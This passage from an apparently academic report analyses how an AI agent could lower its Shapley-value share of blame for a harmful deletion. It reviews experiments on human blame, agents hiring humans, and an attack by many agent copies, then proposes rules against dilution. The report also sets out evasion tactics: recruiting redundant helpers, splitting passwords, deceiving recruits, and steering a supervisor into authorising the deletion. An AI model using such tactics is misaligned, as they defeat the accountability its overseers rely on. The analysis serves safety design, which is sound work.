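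Li and Schnedler's model is about getting work done, so it applies only loosely to deliberate harm. Still, a designer who penalizes only clearly established responsibility may find that one recruit removes A's entire penalty and leaves B with nothing to be compensated for. Li and Schnedler propose naming one member as responsible in advance and ruling out blame for the others, since otherwise the manager's threat to blame the named member isn't credible. Naming A as the keeper of the archive would stop dilution, but it would also penalize A for deletions it had no part in, which a penalty on A's own share was supposed to avoid.

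### A checklist for designers

- **Shape of the penalty.** Divide a share of 1 in several ways, including among many agents, and add up the resulting penalties. If any division totals less than the undivided penalty by more than the recruits would cost, even informed and fully compensated recruits will make the plan cheaper. Include any informal threshold below which nobody investigates.
- **What recruits know.** Check whether an agent that receives a request can find out what the action will do and how much blame it would carry. If it can't, assume that A pays no compensation.
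- **Comparable penalties.** Find out which agents within A's reach have a penalty for blame, how large it is, and whether anyone can actually impose it. One unpenalized agent is enough to cut A's cost from 12 to 7, and if that agent can act under several identities that look independent, the cost may fall further.
- **Side payments.** Under a linear penalty with informed and equally penalized recruits, payments between agents are harmless, because A loses money on every recruit. Under a squared penalty they let A recruit agents that would otherwise refuse. Changing the shape of the penalty is probably easier than policing payments, since agents without money might still trade access or future favours. Economists are also wary of bans. Polinsky and Shavell would let firms reimburse their employees' fines if the combined penalties equal the harm. Mullin and Snyder (2009) find few circumstances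 that justify penalizing employees as well as the firm, and fewer still that justify banning reimbursement, because fines that a firm can't reimburse expose employees of law-abiding firms to the risk of mistaken prosecution.

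## Checking the worry against experiments and AI agents in use

The earlier calculations show what a recruiter would gain if penalties followed the Shapley value. Whether people assign blame this way is an empirical question, as is whether AI agents can find recruits at all. Psychologists have good evidence on how people judge groups, but the evidence on AI agents is newer and much thinner.

### Whether ratings of blame add up to a fixed total

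In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues (2020) asked 144 online participants about an oil spill modelled on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. One company made the decisions about installing a faulty rig, another installed it and a third owned it. Participants rated each company separately, from 0 ("not at all to blame") to 100 ("entirely to blame"). The averages were about 79 for the company that decided, 61 for the installer and 46 for the owner. These add up to 186, so participants were not dividing a fixed 100 points among the companies.

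The same participants then had to split exactly 100 per cent of the blame, and on average they gave the three companies 44, 32 and 22 per cent. Dividing each of the earlier ratings by their sum gives 42, 33 and 25 per cent (own calculation). Participants seem to have scaled their ratings down to total 100 per cent, much as Niu and colleagues normalize Shapley shares, though the separate ratings they had just given may have guided them. Still, people can evidently divide a fixed total when asked, but don't impose one on themselves otherwise. A designer who wants efficiency therefore needs a practical reason for it and can't rely on ordinary judgement.

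Giving up the fixed total doesn't necessarily stop dilution. In *Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010), 69 participants each played ten rounds of a game with three computer players. Everyone counted the triangles in a diagram. In one version, the team lost if the players' errors added up to more than 6. In another, it lost if any player was off by more than 2. In the third, it won if at least one player's count was exact. After each round, participants rated every player's responsibility from 0 to 10 on separate sliders.

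Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared these ratings with three models. One makes responsibility proportional to a player's accuracy or error. Another gives a player full responsibility if a different answer would have changed the result, and none otherwise. The model that fitted best came from the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern. It gives a player responsibility of

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made that player's answer decisive. The median correlation with participants' ratings was 0.61 for this model, 0.42 for the proportional one and 0.46 for the all-or-nothing one. It was also the best fit for 52 of the 69 participants.

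Chockler and Halpern's model has no fixed total. If four people win a tug-of-war that any three of them could have won, each bears a responsibility of one half, which adds up to 2. In the archive case, if A and B split the password, each could have stopped the deletion, so each bears 1 and A gains nothing by involving B. But if each sends a command that would be enough alone, A's choice would have mattered only if B had held back, so A bears one half. With $k$ such recruits, A bears $1/(k+1)$, the same as its Shapley share (own calculations). A rule can thus fit human judgement fairly well and have no fixed total, yet still let A lower its responsibility by recruiting agents it doesn't need.

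The correlation supports that reward less strongly than it may seem to, because it measures whether ratings rise and fall with the model's predictions. It would be just as high if participants lowered their ratings only slightly where the model predicts they would halve them.

### How far blame falls when others are also at fault

All the players in the triangle game had the same role, so its results also fit the simpler explanation that people divide a fixed amount of blame equally among everyone who did badly. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) tested this explanation in *Finding fault*, using teams whose members had different roles. A team of four succeeds only if two essential players both succeed and at least one of the other two, here called the target and the stand-in, does too. If the target fails, the stand-in's success makes up for it.

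Participants rated how much each player was to blame for the team's loss. The 83 students in Jerusalem used a seven-point scale, and the 61 in London used a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives the target's average rating alongside three predictions. The Shapley shares were calculated for this report, and the other two predictions follow from Zultan and colleagues' definitions.

| Who succeeded | Equal split | Chockler and Halpern | Shapley value | Jerusalem (7 points) | London (0 to 10) |
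|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| Only the stand-in | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| Only one essential player | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| Both essential players | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | not asked | 6.95 |

Under an equal split, the target would get the same blame whether the stand-in or one essential player succeeded. But participants in both cities blamed the target less when the stand-in had succeeded. They evidently cared about how the players' contributions fitted together, as well as how many had failed.

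Zultan and colleagues didn't test the Shapley value, but it correctly predicts the order of the London averages. That match is not strong evidence, because the difference between the first and third rows was not statistically significant in either city. The Shapley value also assigns the essential players more blame than the other two when everyone fails, as participants did, whereas Chockler and Halpern's model assigns all four the same blame.

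The sizes of the differences matter more for recruiting, and the Shapley value matches them poorly. In the last row, the target and the stand-in together lose the round. If an essential player also fails, that failure alone would have lost the round, just as B's command alone would delete the archive. When both essential players fail, the target's Shapley share falls from 1/2 to 1/12, a drop of five sixths, but the London participants lowered their average rating from 6.95 to 5.75, a drop of about one sixth. They also gave the target 3.69 when only the stand-in had succeeded, although the target is then a dummy with a Shapley share of zero.

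A rating of 10 meant "very much" to blame, so a rating of 5 needn't mean half as much blame. But suppose a penalty followed such ratings and two recruits lowered it by a sixth. In the earlier example, A pays 12 for acting alone and 1 to find each recruit. A's penalty would fall to 10 and recruiting would cost 2, so A would only break even. An equal Shapley split would have cut A's total cost to 6 (own calculation).

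### Punishment for acting in a group

Observers might blame somebody less without wanting to punish them less, so Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022) asked directly about punishment in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*. In their first experiment, 1,002 participants each read four stories about people who acted either alone or in a group. In one story, Stacey realizes that a climbing harness may be unsafe but still straps Kate into it and asks her to go first, and Kate falls to her death. In the group version, Stacey acts with Anita and James. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much punishment Stacey deserved.

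They punished group members less than lone offenders for both intentional and accidental deaths. Compared with group members, lone offenders had about 1.8 times the odds of a harsher rating for an intentional death and about 1.5 times the odds for an accidental one (converted here from the published coefficients). They did not punish group members less when an attempt to kill someone failed.

The second experiment had 752 participants and used a 100-point scale. Its stories covered less serious harms, such as deliberately breaking someone's leg, and acts that disgusted people but had no obvious victim. Across all the stories, lone offenders received about 3 points more than group members. In an unplanned analysis of only the first stories each participant read, the gap was about 6 points for harmful acts and statistically indistinguishable from zero for disgusting acts. A further experiment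 with 479 participants and only disgusting acts also found no reliable gap. For comparison, a penalty proportional to the Shapley value would fall by two thirds if a lone offender became one of three interchangeable offenders.

Keshmirian and colleagues infer that when people act together, observers discount each offender's causal contribution to the harm but not their intentions. That would explain why a failed attempt attracts the same punishment whether the offender acted alone or with others, since it caused no harm to share. If they are right, A can expect observers to be more lenient about the lost archive because B helped, but not about A's plan to delete it, which a Shapley penalty ignores because it counts only the loss.

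Other findings on punishment are mixed. Keshmirian and colleagues describe an archival study in which judges gave lone offenders harsher sentences than group offenders for comparable crimes, but the same effect did not appear in a small follow-up experiment with invented robberies. In a study of unfair behaviour in games, the victims punished groups and individuals alike. In another study, people considered cheats less dishonest if they cheated in a group, but any difference in the punishment they recommended was too uncertain to count as a finding. The reduction is probably real for serious harm, but nothing here suggests it is nearly as large as under the Shapley value.

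### Getting someone else to do it

In most of these experiments the offenders are equals, whereas a recruiter starts the plan and persuades others to join. But the oil-spill participants put the most blame on the originator, the company that made the decision. They also wanted to fine it 75 per cent of a month's profit, compared with 61 per cent for the installer and 49 per cent for the owner.

Gantman and colleagues also used a story in which a company chairman approves a profitable programme that harms the environment, and his vice-president carries it out. In the first version, with 56 participants, the vice-president proposes the programme. Participants who read that the environment was harmed gave the two men almost the same average responsibility, 78 and 77 out of 100. In the second version, with 164 participants, the chairman devises the programme himself. Average responsibility was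 then 73 for the chairman and 64 for the vice-president, and the recommended penalties were 66 and 52 per cent of a month's income.

The versions ran five years apart with different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people hold the originator more responsible when they can see whose idea it was. The Shapley value can't reflect this if the plan needs both men, because symmetry then gives them equal shares.

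A recruiter can be blamed more than the recruit and still be blamed less than if they had acted alone. Gantman and colleagues cite an experiment by Paharia and others (2009) in which people held an agent less responsible for having someone else carry out a harmful intention than for carrying it out personally. A recruiter cares about the comparison with acting alone, so the archive designer could assign A more blame than B and still leave A with a reason to approach B.

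Blame seems to depend heavily on whether observers can tell that the recruiter used the other person deliberately. Gantman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Phillips and Shaw in which a government causes a food shortage and hungry workers attack a village. Participants held the government more responsible than the workers if it caused the shortage in order to manipulate them, but put more of the blame on the workers if it had no such plan. A recruiter can therefore gain by hiding its plan, even from observers who would judge it harshly if they knew.

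*How responsibility attributions to self and others relate to outcome ownership* found that, in groups of three, people hold the member who receives the outcome of a joint decision more responsible than members who contributed equally but receive nothing. If the same holds for deliberate harm, observers would assign A more than an equal share of the blame when only A gained from the deletion. This is an extrapolation, because the decisions in that study led to a reward or no reward.

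These experiments measure what observers think after the harm is done, which a would-be offender might not anticipate, so they don't show that people involve others in order to be blamed less. Experiments on delegation, in which participants can hand an unfair choice to someone else, come closer to testing that motive.

People also tend to feel less responsible for what they do in a group than for what they do alone, which is a separate effect. Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco, in *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives*, asked group members to apportion responsibility for their group's performance. Responsibility was spread more thinly in larger groups, as one would expect if members were dividing a fixed amount. But after a failure, members of pairs tended to attribute more responsibility to their partner than they did after a success, while members of groups of four tended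 to accept the blame.

These feelings don't change the penalty a designer imposes on A. But if B feels hardly responsible, B may accept too little compensation for being recruited.

### AI agents as employers

AI agents can already post tasks and pay people to do them on RentAHuman, an online marketplace launched in February 2026. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 adverts publicly visible on 20 February. Many sought more than one worker, and together the adverts offered 12,049 places.

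Ninety-nine of the adverts came through channels designed for software, 47 through the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools) and 52 through the site's ordinary programming interface. People could have posted some of them with a script, but some details point to automation. One account posted 20 adverts with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another system asked workers to telephone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer directly to a program.

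Very few of the places led to a hire. Mehta and Deshkumar report that posters had filled 0.8 per cent of them overall, with rates of 0.4 per cent for those advertised through the programming interface and 0.3 per cent for those advertised through the Model Context Protocol. Elsewhere they write that 295 of the 303 adverts were at least partly filled, but their table lists only 85 adverts as assigned, partly filled or completed. The 295 is probably a count of places, which would make the overall rate 2.4 per cent (own calculation). Of the 37 adverts marked as completed, 35 had no filled places.

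Lack of interest from workers doesn't explain this. The adverts attracted roughly 30,000 or 51,000 applications, depending on which of the paper's two totals is correct, and the median pay was only $25 per worker. Hiring figures may also miss some of the work. One author applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Other applicants may also have worked unpaid. The dataset covers only about two weeks around the site's launch, so its low hiring rate is weak evidence of what agents could arrange on a more established site.

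For a designer worried about dilution, the workers' lack of information is more troubling than the small number who found work. The site listed 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that used a software channel. Workers could see their task but not its purpose, and one account appeared under three names. Most of the adverts were harmless, but eight were for creating accounts in bulk or for fraudulent purposes, and four were for impersonating another person professionally. A worker who doesn't know the purpose of a task can't ask for compensation for the blame it might bring.

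Mehta and Deshkumar can't rule out that a person was behind any given advert. One, posted by an account called "Clawdia", was for taking a cold soft drink to a particular door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body", and received 31 applications. Either advert could have come from an autonomous agent or from a person having fun with one. The marketplace shows that software can reach willing human recruits cheaply, but not how often an AI agent has decided to do so by itself.

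### Copies of the same model

AI agents can also act alongside other AI agents. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face the previous month. If any one of the 700 could have caused the harm alone, and each counted as a separate contributor, each would have a Shapley share of 1/700, or about 0.14 per cent. If all 700 counted as one agent, that agent would bear all the blame (own calculation). Neither figure estimates a real agent's share, because knowing how many agents joined isn't enough to tell which were needed. But if agents are copies of one model, their shares can depend heavily on whether the copies count as independent.

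If A and B always make the same choice, it makes little sense to count them separately, because there is only one decision. The 1,200 agents didn't all make the same choice, but that doesn't make them independent, since those who joined may have influenced one another or faced similar circumstances. Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that organizing several agents together brings correlated failures as well as the benefits of specialization.

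A shared model doesn't settle the matter by itself, either. Zhu and Cai analyse an agent as a combination of a model, the software that runs it, the environment it acts in and the person or institution that gives it authority. Two copies of a model may therefore have different permissions and work for different people. If B runs on the same model as A but answers to another company and can see information that A can't, it could well refuse a request that A would accept.

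Correlation also affects how easily A can find a recruit. Suppose A asks ten copies and each has a 58 per cent chance of agreeing, roughly the proportion that joined the attack. If their decisions are independent, at least one will almost certainly agree. If all ten always decide alike, A has only a 58 per cent chance of finding any recruit, though if it succeeds it gets all ten (own calculation). A single incident can't show which case is closer to the truth, but experimenters could find out by repeating the same request many times and checking how often copies give the same answer, and whether changing one copy's answer changes another's.

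### Capability without a known motive

No known case shows an AI agent recruiting others to lower its own share of the blame. Neither the number of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack nor anything in the RentAHuman study is evidence of that motive. Many tasks on the RentAHuman marketplace needed a human body, a telephone call or a person's identity, so software had an obvious practical reason to seek help. Diluting blame is a more plausible motive when an agent recruits help it doesn't need, for example by getting a second delete command for an archive it can delete alone.

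The absence of such cases isn't very reassuring, because there is no sign that any of these agents faced a penalty that depended on its share of blame. Without one, they had no penalty to reduce by recruiting others. We can't tell from records of past behaviour whether agents would start recruiting after a designer introduced such a penalty.

An experiment could test whether agents recruit helpers to dilute their own blame. Researchers could give an agent a harmful task in a simulated environment, make sure it can complete the task alone, and let it invite others at a small loss to itself. In one condition, its penalty would be proportional to its Shapley share. In the other, its penalty would stay the same however many agents joined. If the agent knew the rule and invited redundant helpers much more often in the first condition, dilution would be the likely reason. The researchers would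 also need to vary how much the helpers knew and how heavily they were penalized, because both affect how much compensation they would demand.

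## Restricting who counts as an independent contributor

Recruiting B halves A's blame because the Shapley value treats B's command as B's own contribution, even if B would never have sent it unasked. A designer who knows that A recruited B can include that fact in the blame game before dividing the blame. Under the permission rule, B's act doesn't count in any group that lacks A. Under the response rule, B is assumed to act in any group that includes A. Each rule alone blocks only some of the plans described so far. Together they block all of them, but they also excuse willing accomplices and give A a reason to find somebody to authorise the deletion.

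Unless stated otherwise, the games below start after the recruits have agreed and use Mu and Najib's baseline. I calculated all shares of blame for the archive from the published definitions.

### The permission rule

Economists developed the permission rule to study hierarchies. *Games with permission structures* (Gilles, Owen and van den Brink, 1991) starts with a seller who values an object at $10 and two buyers who value it at $20 and $30. The Shapley value divides the $30 that the three can achieve together into $21.67 for the seller, $1.67 for the first buyer and $6.67 for the second. If the first buyer owns the object and the seller only has the use of it, no sale can go ahead without the first buyer's consent. The seller and the first buyer then get $13.33 each, and the second buyer gets $3.33. The veto makes the first buyer's share eight times as large, although that buyer still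 values the object at $20.

In their model, a player's superiors are everyone with a veto over the player, including the superiors of its superiors. A member of a group counts only if all its superiors are in the group too. If $\sigma(S)$ stands for the members of $S$ who pass this test, the restricted game is

$$v^P(S) = v(\sigma(S))$$

The Shapley value then divides $v^P$ in the usual way. To apply this to the archive, the designer treats the recruiter, A, as the superior, so B's command counts only in groups that contain A. This stretches the original meaning a little, because A may have no power to stop B once B has agreed. The rule rests instead on the claim that B would not have acted unless A had asked.

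Gilles and colleagues also prove a result that makes the shares easy to calculate. In each of the all-needed games that make up $v$, the permission rule adds the members' superiors to the list of agents needed. As before, $u_{AB}$ is the game in which A and B are both needed. If A and B each send a command that would be enough alone, the game is $u_A + u_B - u_{AB}$. If A recruited B, the rule adds A to $u_B$, which turns it into $u_{AB}$ and cancels the last term. Only $u_A$ remains, so A bears all the blame.

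If A and B split the password, the game is $u_{AB}$ even without the permission rule. That game already requires A, so the rule changes nothing and A bears 1/2 of the blame. Likewise, if A recruits $k$ people and the plan needs everyone, A's share under the rule is still $1/(k+1)$.

Researchers have already applied permission structures to liability. In *The permission-Owen value*, by Abe, Lowing and colleagues, the analyst specifies groups of players in advance, and the permission relationships hold between those groups. This could suit cases where one company's agents recruit another's.

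### The response rule

With a split password, Mu and Najib's baseline makes A alone appear unable to delete anything, because it assumes that B refuses to enter its half. That is a reasonable assumption about a bystander, but A has already secured B's agreement. The response rule drops the assumption for recruits and keeps it for everyone else. Let $\rho(S)$ be the group $S$ plus everyone its members recruited, directly or through others. The new game is

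$$v^R(S) = v(\rho(S))$$

Another way to understand this is through the causal models that Baier and colleagues survey, in which an *intervention* sets some variables directly, overriding their usual causes, and the other variables follow from their own equations. Let $a$ be 1 if A does its part of the plan, which includes asking B, and let $b$ be 1 if B does its part. Because B acts when asked, $b = a$, so setting $a$ to 1 also sets $b$ to 1, and the archive is lost. The resulting change in harm is the *total effect* of A's conduct, while the *direct effect* is the change when $b$ is held fixed. With a split password and $b$ held at 0, A's direct effect is zero, but the response rule assigns A the total effect, which is the whole loss.

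Causal versions of the Shapley value, which researchers use to explain machine-learning predictions, work similarly. They set the features in a group and let any features that depend on them respond. But an intervention can set $b$ to 1 while $a$ stays at 0, because it overrides the equation $b = a$. The response rule likewise allows B to act without A, which the permission rule forbids. If B's command is enough alone, B's value under the response rule is therefore 1, and B takes half the blame for something it would not have done by itself.

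A designer who applies both rules assumes that recruits act if and only if their recruiter does. The value of a group $S$ then becomes $v(\rho(\sigma(S)))$.

### Three plans under each rule

The table gives every blame game for three plans: two commands that would each be enough, a split password, and a deletion that needs B's key and a command from either A or C. In each plan, A recruited everyone else.

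| Plan | Group | No restriction | Permission | Response | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B suffices | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B both needed | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B needed with A or C | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
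| | A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | B, C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Applying the Shapley value to each column gives A these shares:

| Plan | No restriction | Permission | Response | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B suffices | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A and B both needed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| B needed with A or C | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |

When A joins a group $S$, it adds $v(S \cup \{A\}) - v(S)$. A can make this difference small by using two separate commands, so that the group could cause the harm without A, or by splitting a password, so that the group still couldn't cause it with A. The permission rule works against separate commands by reducing $v(S)$, because recruits count for nothing in groups without A. The response rule works against a split password by increasing $v(S \cup \{A\})$, because A's arrival brings in all its recruits.

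The plan with the key uses both methods, so neither rule fully restores A's share. Under the permission rule, B and C can no longer delete the archive without A, but A still needs B. Under the response rule, A no longer needs to wait for B, but B and C can still act before A. That happens in two of the six joining orders, so A loses 1/3.

A penalty based on only one rule would influence which plan A chooses. A would split passwords under the permission rule and collect duplicate commands under the response rule. Each rule still limits how far A can reduce its share. If A recruited everyone else, its share under either rule is at least an equal share, $1/(k+1)$ with $k$ recruits. Without either rule, A could reduce its share to 1/1,260 with ten agents, or to zero by persuading B to send the only command. Each rule alone raises that zero to 1/2, and both together raise it to 1.

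The rules also increase the recruiter's share when the recruit adds to the damage. If A can delete only half of the archive and recruits B to delete the other half, A's ordinary Shapley share stays at 1/2. Either rule alone raises it to 3/4, and the two together raise it to 1.

Under both rules, recruiting can't reduce A's share, and the proof is simple. The recruits become dummies because their acts depend entirely on A. When A joins a group of other agents, it now adds the harm the group can do with A and its recruits, minus the harm the group could have done without them. This is at least as much as A would have added by itself, provided that A and its recruits can do at least as much harm as A could do alone and the other agents can do no more than before. The proof covers redesigned plans, but it assumes that the designer knows who all of A's recruits are and that A recruited them.

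### The baseline matters again

If only one of the new rules is in place, a designer can no longer choose freely between the games of imposed and preventable harm. Applying the permission rule to imposed harm gives the same shares as applying the response rule to preventable harm, and this still holds after swapping the two rules.

The proof uses the dual game $d_v$. Removing from $N$ the agents who still count after the members of $S$ have left, $\sigma(N \setminus S)$, leaves the members of $S$ and everyone who depends on their permission, which is $\rho(S)$. The dual of the permission game is therefore

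$$v(N) - v(\sigma(N \setminus S)) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \rho(S)) = d_v(\rho(S))$$

This is the response rule applied to the dual of $v$. So if a designer adopts the permission rule to stop duplicate commands but measures preventable harm, as Friedenberg and Halpern do, A bears 1/2 for the duplicate commands and 1 for the split password. The rule then blocks the split password instead of the duplicate commands. Using both rules avoids this problem as long as each recruit has one recruiter.

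### Willing accomplices and shared recruiters

Under both rules, B bears no blame in any of the three plans. That may be right if A tricked B into thinking the deletion was routine maintenance, but the result is the same if B knew what would happen, wanted the archive gone and could easily have refused. A penalty based on B's share would therefore give B no reason to refuse, and investigators could no longer use the shares to compare a reluctant helper with an enthusiastic one.

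No change to the formula can fix this while the total stays at 1 and no share is negative. If A must bear as much blame for deleting the archive with B as for deleting it alone, A bears all of it, leaving none for B. The designer has to accept some dilution, excuse B, or assign more than 1 in total.

Both rules can also make A answer for things it never requested. Suppose A asks B to help delete the archive, and B also deletes a customer database. Gilles and colleagues define permission between players, so a simple application would make all of B's acts depend on A. A would bear half the blame for the database under the permission rule alone and all of it under both rules together. A designer can avoid this by treating the two losses as separate games and recording A as B's recruiter only in the game about the archive. Because of additivity, the designer can then add the shares from the two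 games. But this requires a record of what A asked for as well as whom it asked.

Recruits with more than one recruiter cause another problem. Suppose A and D both urge B to delete the archive, and B sends the only command. Gilles and colleagues require permission from every superior, so the permission rule gives A, B and D 1/3 each. They contrast this with a *disjunctive* version, which requires permission from only one superior. B is then in the same position as the agent with the key, and the shares are 1/6 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/6 for D. The disjunctive version fits the facts better if either request alone would have persuaded B. When the permission and response rules are applied together, A and D bear 1/2 each under either version. A can therefore halve its blame by getting D to make the same request, unless investigators discover that A recruited D too.

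### Asking for authorisation

A can also try to reduce its share by recruiting a superior. Suppose A deletes the archive alone, but first gets approval from D, its supervisor. Under the ordinary Shapley value, D is a dummy and A bears 1. If the designer treats D as A's superior, the permission rule counts A's act only in groups that contain D, so each bears 1/2. The response rule alone also gives them 1/2 each, because D's approval is enough to make A act. When the two rules are combined, A's act depends entirely on D, so D bears 1 and A bears 0.

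Blame is diluted further as more people sign off. Gilles and colleagues show that when players produce value independently, the permission rule divides each player's contribution equally among that player and all its superiors. An agent with three superiors would therefore keep a quarter of the blame for harm it caused alone.

In another of their examples, two workers produce everything. Each can produce 1 alone, and together they produce 5. Four managers produce nothing, but some or all of them must approve what each worker does. The workers get 10/12 and 9/12, less than a third of the total, and the managers get the rest. If the total were blame, this division would let two agents who did all the damage assign more than two thirds of the blame to others who only approved their actions, though it may be a fair account of who holds power in a firm.

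This loophole is worse than the dilution the rules were meant to stop. The earlier penalty of 12 deters A from acting alone when the deletion is worth 8 to it. If D authorises the deletion while both rules are in force, A receives no penalty. If D is an agent that faces no penalty either, it has no reason to withhold approval. A also doesn't need to find an agent with access to the archive.

A rule about authorisation can limit how far the blame spreads. *Games with a local permission structure* (Dietz, 2014) proposes that a player should need its predecessors' permission to produce something itself, but not to let its own successors act. If D approves A's act and E approves D's approval, A bears 1/2 of the blame, because only its direct authoriser shares it. Under the usual permission rule, E shares it too and A bears 1/3. But local permission also lets a recruiter avoid blame by working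 through an intermediary. Suppose A asks B to find someone, B recruits C, and C deletes the archive. The usual rule gives each of them 1/3, while the local rule gives B and C 1/2 each and A nothing.

### Counting only instigators

A better fix is to count an authoriser as a superior only if it instigated the plan. If A had the idea and D only approved it, D is not A's superior. If D's approval was a formality, D is a dummy and A bears all the blame. If the system won't delete an archive without D's approval, A and D are both needed, and A has in effect recruited D. Both rules then assign all the blame to A. But if D had the idea and told A to carry it out, D bears all the blame.

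This is roughly what a designer wants from a rule against dilution, but it excuses a supervisor who approves deletions without reading them. It also gives A a reason to make its idea look like D's. A could report that storage is running out, list the archive as the largest item and ask for instructions. D might then order the deletion without realizing that A had steered the decision. Deciding who instigated the plan can be as hard as deciding whether A "tried" to prevent a shutdown.

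The designer could also set a minimum share, $m$, for any agent that could have refused. A would then bear at least $m$ for carrying out D's plan, and a willing recruit would bear at least $m$ for carrying out A's. If the total stays at 1, however, these shares must come out of the instigator's. With $k$ willing recruits, an instigator that would otherwise bear everything bears $1 - km$, so recruiting others would again reduce its blame.

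With a penalty of 12 per unit, each uncompensated recruit lowers A's penalty by $12m$ and adds a recruiting cost of 1, so A gains by recruiting if the minimum $m$ is above 1/12. At $m = 0.1$, for example, nine recruits would lower A's total cost from 12 to 10.2. A minimum below 1/12 removes this gain, but then A's penalty for deleting the archive on D's instructions is less than 1, and the deletion is worth 8 to it. Deterring A in that case would require a minimum above 2/3, which two willing agents can't both have when the total is 1.

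A small minimum share of blame still records that somebody took part, and it would deter agents who have little to gain, but it can't replace finding the instigator. The minimum could instead be added on top of the instigator's full share, but then the total would no longer be fixed.

### Who should count as a contributor

The designer could avoid excusing every accomplice by applying the two rules only to recruits that fail an eligibility test. A recruit passes, and counts as an independent contributor, only if it knew enough about the plan and was free to refuse. Otherwise its share returns to its recruiter. The legal doctrine of innocent agency similarly holds people responsible for what they do through an unwitting person.

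The order of the calculation matters. Suppose A and B knowingly split the password, so each bears 1/2. A then deceives C into standing ready to supply A's half. The Shapley shares become 1/6 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/6 for C. If the designer adds C's share to A's only after computing these shares, A bears 1/3. Deceiving C has still reduced A's blame and increased B's, even though B had no part in the deception.

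It is better to apply both rules to C alone, making C's act depend on A before dividing the blame. C then becomes a dummy, and A and B go back to 1/2 each. The earlier proof that recruiting can't reduce A's share also holds when the rules apply only to some contributors, if every recruit A adds has failed the test.

*Freedom to refuse.* Mu and Najib come close to this condition. They adapt a test for causes called the "necessary element of a sufficient set", under which an agent is responsible if some group's conduct guarantees the harm with the agent included but not with the agent left out. They connect this test with the principle that a responsible agent must have had an alternative that could have prevented the outcome.

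The test depends on which actions the modeller gives each agent. Suppose somebody threatened B so severely that refusing was not a real option. If the model still lists "refuse" among B's actions, B can be responsible just as a volunteer can. If the modeller removes "refuse" and B's command alone is enough to destroy the archive, the archive is lost whatever A does, so there is no avoidable harm to divide and A bears no blame either. To avoid this, the modeller has to make B's act depend on A's request, which applying both rules to B does.

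Freedom may also be limited without a threat. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) is a Google DeepMind paper on how AI agents should assign tasks to one another and to people. It borrows a term from research on organisations, the *zone of indifference*, which means the range of instructions that somebody carries out without thinking critically about them. Tomašev and colleagues say that safety training and system instructions define this zone for current AI systems, and that a model complies with any request that doesn't clearly violate them. They also warn that an agent may be reluctant to challenge a request because its training has made it too eager to please or to follow instructions.

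If B would have obeyed almost any request from A, the response rule describes B accurately, and there is little reason to treat B as an independent contributor. A designer could test this by giving copies of B many similar requests, some harmless and some harmful, and checking whether the copies refuse the harmful ones more often. A single refusal would be weak evidence of independence, as would B's statement that it felt free to refuse.

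To meet the knowledge condition, B should know what its act will do and have some reason to think that nobody with authority wants it done, though it doesn't need to know every detail. A worker on RentAHuman who can see a task but not its purpose would usually fail this condition. The threshold matters because A and B have opposite interests in whether B meets it. If B's command duplicates A's, A's share of the blame is 1 if B was ignorant and 1/2 if B knew, so A benefits from telling B the truth. B's share is 0 if it was ignorant and 1/2 if it knew, so B benefits from not asking. The test should therefore also count what B could have found out with reasonable effort.

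Informed recruits may want compensation, which limits the danger of A's incentive to be honest. Under the eligibility test, if A deceives B, A loses 13 in total instead of 7, because B's share returns to A. If A tells the truth and B demands full compensation, A also loses 13. A therefore gains nothing either way, and a willing accomplice still bears half the blame.

But B may know everything, be free to refuse, and still accept the blame without compensation because it faces no penalty. A then pays 7. To stop this, the designer needs a third condition, that the recruit faces a penalty comparable to A's. An unpenalized recruit would not count, and its share would return to A. The designer loses little by excusing such a recruit, because a share of the blame would not have affected the recruit's behaviour. This condition is harder to defend as a description of responsibility, since B's responsibility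 surely doesn't depend on whether somebody can penalize it. It is easier to defend if the designer says openly that the shares are for setting penalties.

The eligibility test with all three conditions seems the most promising of these options. A's share still falls when A has a knowing accomplice, so the test relies on the accomplice's own penalty to make recruiting unprofitable. It therefore has the same weaknesses as the compensation argument, including accomplices who want the archive gone themselves and thresholds below which nobody investigates.

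### Evidence on who recruited whom

The ordinary Shapley value doesn't depend on who proposed the plan. Under the two new rules, A bears the full blame of 1 if it recruited B and 0 if B recruited it. Each agent then has a strong reason to say the other proposed the plan, and an error by the investigator could move all the blame to the wrong one. A and B may also have talked each other into it. Gilles and colleagues exclude players who can veto each other, so a designer needs a separate rule for joint plans, and an equal split seems natural.

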